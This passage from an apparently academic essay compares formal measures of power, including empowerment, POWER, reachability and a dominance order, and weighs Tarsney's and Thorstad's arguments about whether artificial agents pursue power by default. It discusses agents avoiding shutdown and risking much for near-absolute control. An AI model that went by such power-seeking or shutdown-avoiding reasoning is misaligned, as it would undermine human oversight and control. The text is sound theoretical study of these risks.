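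Oberman also suggests that Heitzig and Potham's measure could replace the guaranteed value, since the analysis needs only a measure that respects the dominance order. But their measure doesn't always respect that order. With the two lamps at $\gamma = 0.9$, it scores the single-flash lamp higher, even though the other lamp dominates it. For a person who makes mistakes, the measure can also fall when a menu gains options.

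### Rankings that predict choices

A measure of power might also be justified if it predicts what agents will choose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether this is possible for agents whose goals we know almost nothing about. Tarsney models such an agent as maximizing expected utility, with a utility function drawn from an unknown probability distribution. The paper assumes only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

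We can still make some predictions while knowing this little. If one situation offers every outcome distribution that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the smaller set of distributions lies inside the larger one without touching its boundary, the agent is practically certain to choose the situation with the larger set. A general-purpose resource such as money or energy might expand an agent's options in this way, because it improves the chances of success for any goal.

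Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking can work. With three outcomes, the proof compares two menus. On the veto menu, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 0.5. On the boost menu, it gets one outcome of its choice with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$, the veto menu is worth $(1+m)/2$ and the boost menu $0.6 + 0.2m$. The agent prefers the veto menu if $m$ is above 1/3.

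Agents that are easy to please therefore want the veto, and agents that are hard to please want the boost. Tarsney's assumptions allow nearly all agents to be of either kind, so neither menu can rank higher without the risk of a wrong prediction. The measures of power split over the same pair:

| Measure | Veto menu | Boost menu |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.585 | 0.214 |
| Average attainable utility, independent uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.600 |
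| Total reachability | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Tarsney concludes that a notion of power based only on first principles must either leave some options unranked or fail to predict choices.

Even when the goal distribution is known, ranking states by POWER doesn't always predict which action is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small world where, under independent uniform rewards and with $\gamma$ approaching 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. POWER averages how much value an agent can obtain across goals, while predicting its action depends on how many goals favour each option.

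No other score could always predict the majority's choice, because majorities can go round in a circle. Consider three dead ends, each of which gives A, B or C at random:

| Dead end | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose every agent values one outcome at 1, another at 0.6 and the third at 0, with all six arrangements equally likely. Compared with green, red moves 0.1 from each of B and C to A, so the two-thirds of agents for whom A isn't the worst outcome prefer red. For the same reason, two-thirds prefer green to blue, and two-thirds prefer blue to red. We can predict the likelier choice for each pair, but no list of scores agrees with all three predictions. The example treats outcomes alike and still works if we give a small probability to every other utility function, so it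 satisfies Tarsney's conditions.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximizer finds it at least as good as any alternative. Nearly perfect control is almost as attractive. Suppose there are a thousand outcomes with independent uniform rewards, and the agent can bring about any one of them with probability 0.99. Only about 0.6% of goals would make the agent prefer a guarantee of one particular outcome to this control.

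Agents may also take large risks for absolute power, depending on what they already have. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, an agent whose present options are worth 0.67 would accept up to a 33% risk of the worst outcome, but one whose options are worth 0.99 would accept only 1%. Tarsney adds that the exception has little bearing on a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can come close to absolute power and seeking it rules out some good lives, such as a quiet, private one.

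### What agents would actually do

Thorstad has another objection to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. Suppose someone can help an old woman across the street or rob her. If we permute the values of the two outcomes, half the permutations favour robbery. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share that favour a crime to three-quarters. But a decent person doesn't become more likely to commit a crime because more crimes are available. Upbringing and learning shaped this person's values, and that process didn't make all the permutations equally likely.

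Thorstad makes a similar point. The reasoning in the Pac-Man example implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. The same reasoning now implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would regard its states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

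The other families have the same weakness. If Dreamland has 100 states, and the agent can stay in any of them or move to any other in one step, all three measures score Dreamland higher than an ordinary room with three such states. One-step empowerment is 6.64 bits against 1.58, POWER under independent uniform rewards is 0.99 against 0.75, and total reachability at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 90.1 against 2.8. If someone treats all the sheep as equivalent, Dreamland becomes a single state, an ordinary trap with the lowest possible score on all three measures.

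Thorstad's argument also limits what Tarsney's positive results can predict, because those results treat outcomes alike too. Tarsney doesn't claim that real artificial agents will have random goals. Both in effect ask for information about how agents acquire their goals. Tarsney needs it to rank the options, and Thorstad needs it to infer behaviour from a ranking.

Neither argument shows that power itself has no complete ranking. A person who would never rob anyone is still able to, and a measure of ability should count that option even if it never affects the person's behaviour. If power is what an agent could do, a measure of it can be correct and still predict behaviour badly. Thorstad recommends that people who warn about power-seeking say which sense of power they mean, since an agent could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to benefit humanity.

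### One measure, a partial order or several

The case for one true measure is weak. Defining power as ability supports using attainable utility but doesn't determine the goal distribution, and empowerment avoids that distribution only by relying on a choice of sensor and horizon. The purpose of the measurement is the only basis these arguments offer for calling a goal distribution correct, so a defender who says that a correct one exists but is still unknown would need to explain what else makes it correct.

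A partial order such as the dominance order is much easier to defend, because nobody has to agree on goals first, but it often leaves two menus unranked. For menus with two outcomes, if we choose the end points of two intervals at random, one interval contains the other only a third of the time. A complete ranking may still be right. Many complete rankings agree with the dominance order wherever it applies, but we lack a reason, independent of goals and purposes, to pick one of them.

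Using several measures has the most support, because people ask different questions about power. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept whatever any of the others suggested. Each friend can get any pizza, so each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense. In Oberman's sense they may have very little, because a friend might be unable to guarantee a single topping if the others stopped deferring. We need to know how the friends actually behave to predict which pizza they will order, and what happens in the worst case to find out how much each depends on the others' goodwill.

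Oberman links the two measures in the advice model to different traditions. The adviser's measure resembles the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise wouldn't. The other measure, the set of futures open to the person, resembles Amartya Sen's account of capability as the lives a person can actually choose. Power over someone and power to do something are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect one formula to measure both.

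One disadvantage is that gains and losses no longer balance. They happen to match in Oberman's example, where at 40% compliance the adviser's power is 0.4 and the person's guaranteed value falls by 0.4 per decision. But the adviser who can only change an obedient person's wallpaper has the maximum power of 1, while the person can lose at most 0.001. We can't describe this as an amount of power moving from one to the other.

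Knowing the purpose also doesn't always determine which formula to use. Two designers might both want a machine to protect a person's ability to achieve unknown goals. The person might have to give up either a choice between two coin tosses or a sure outcome. Average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards is higher for the choice, while Heitzig and Potham's measure can be the same for both. The designers would still have to decide how much a choice between gambles is worth.
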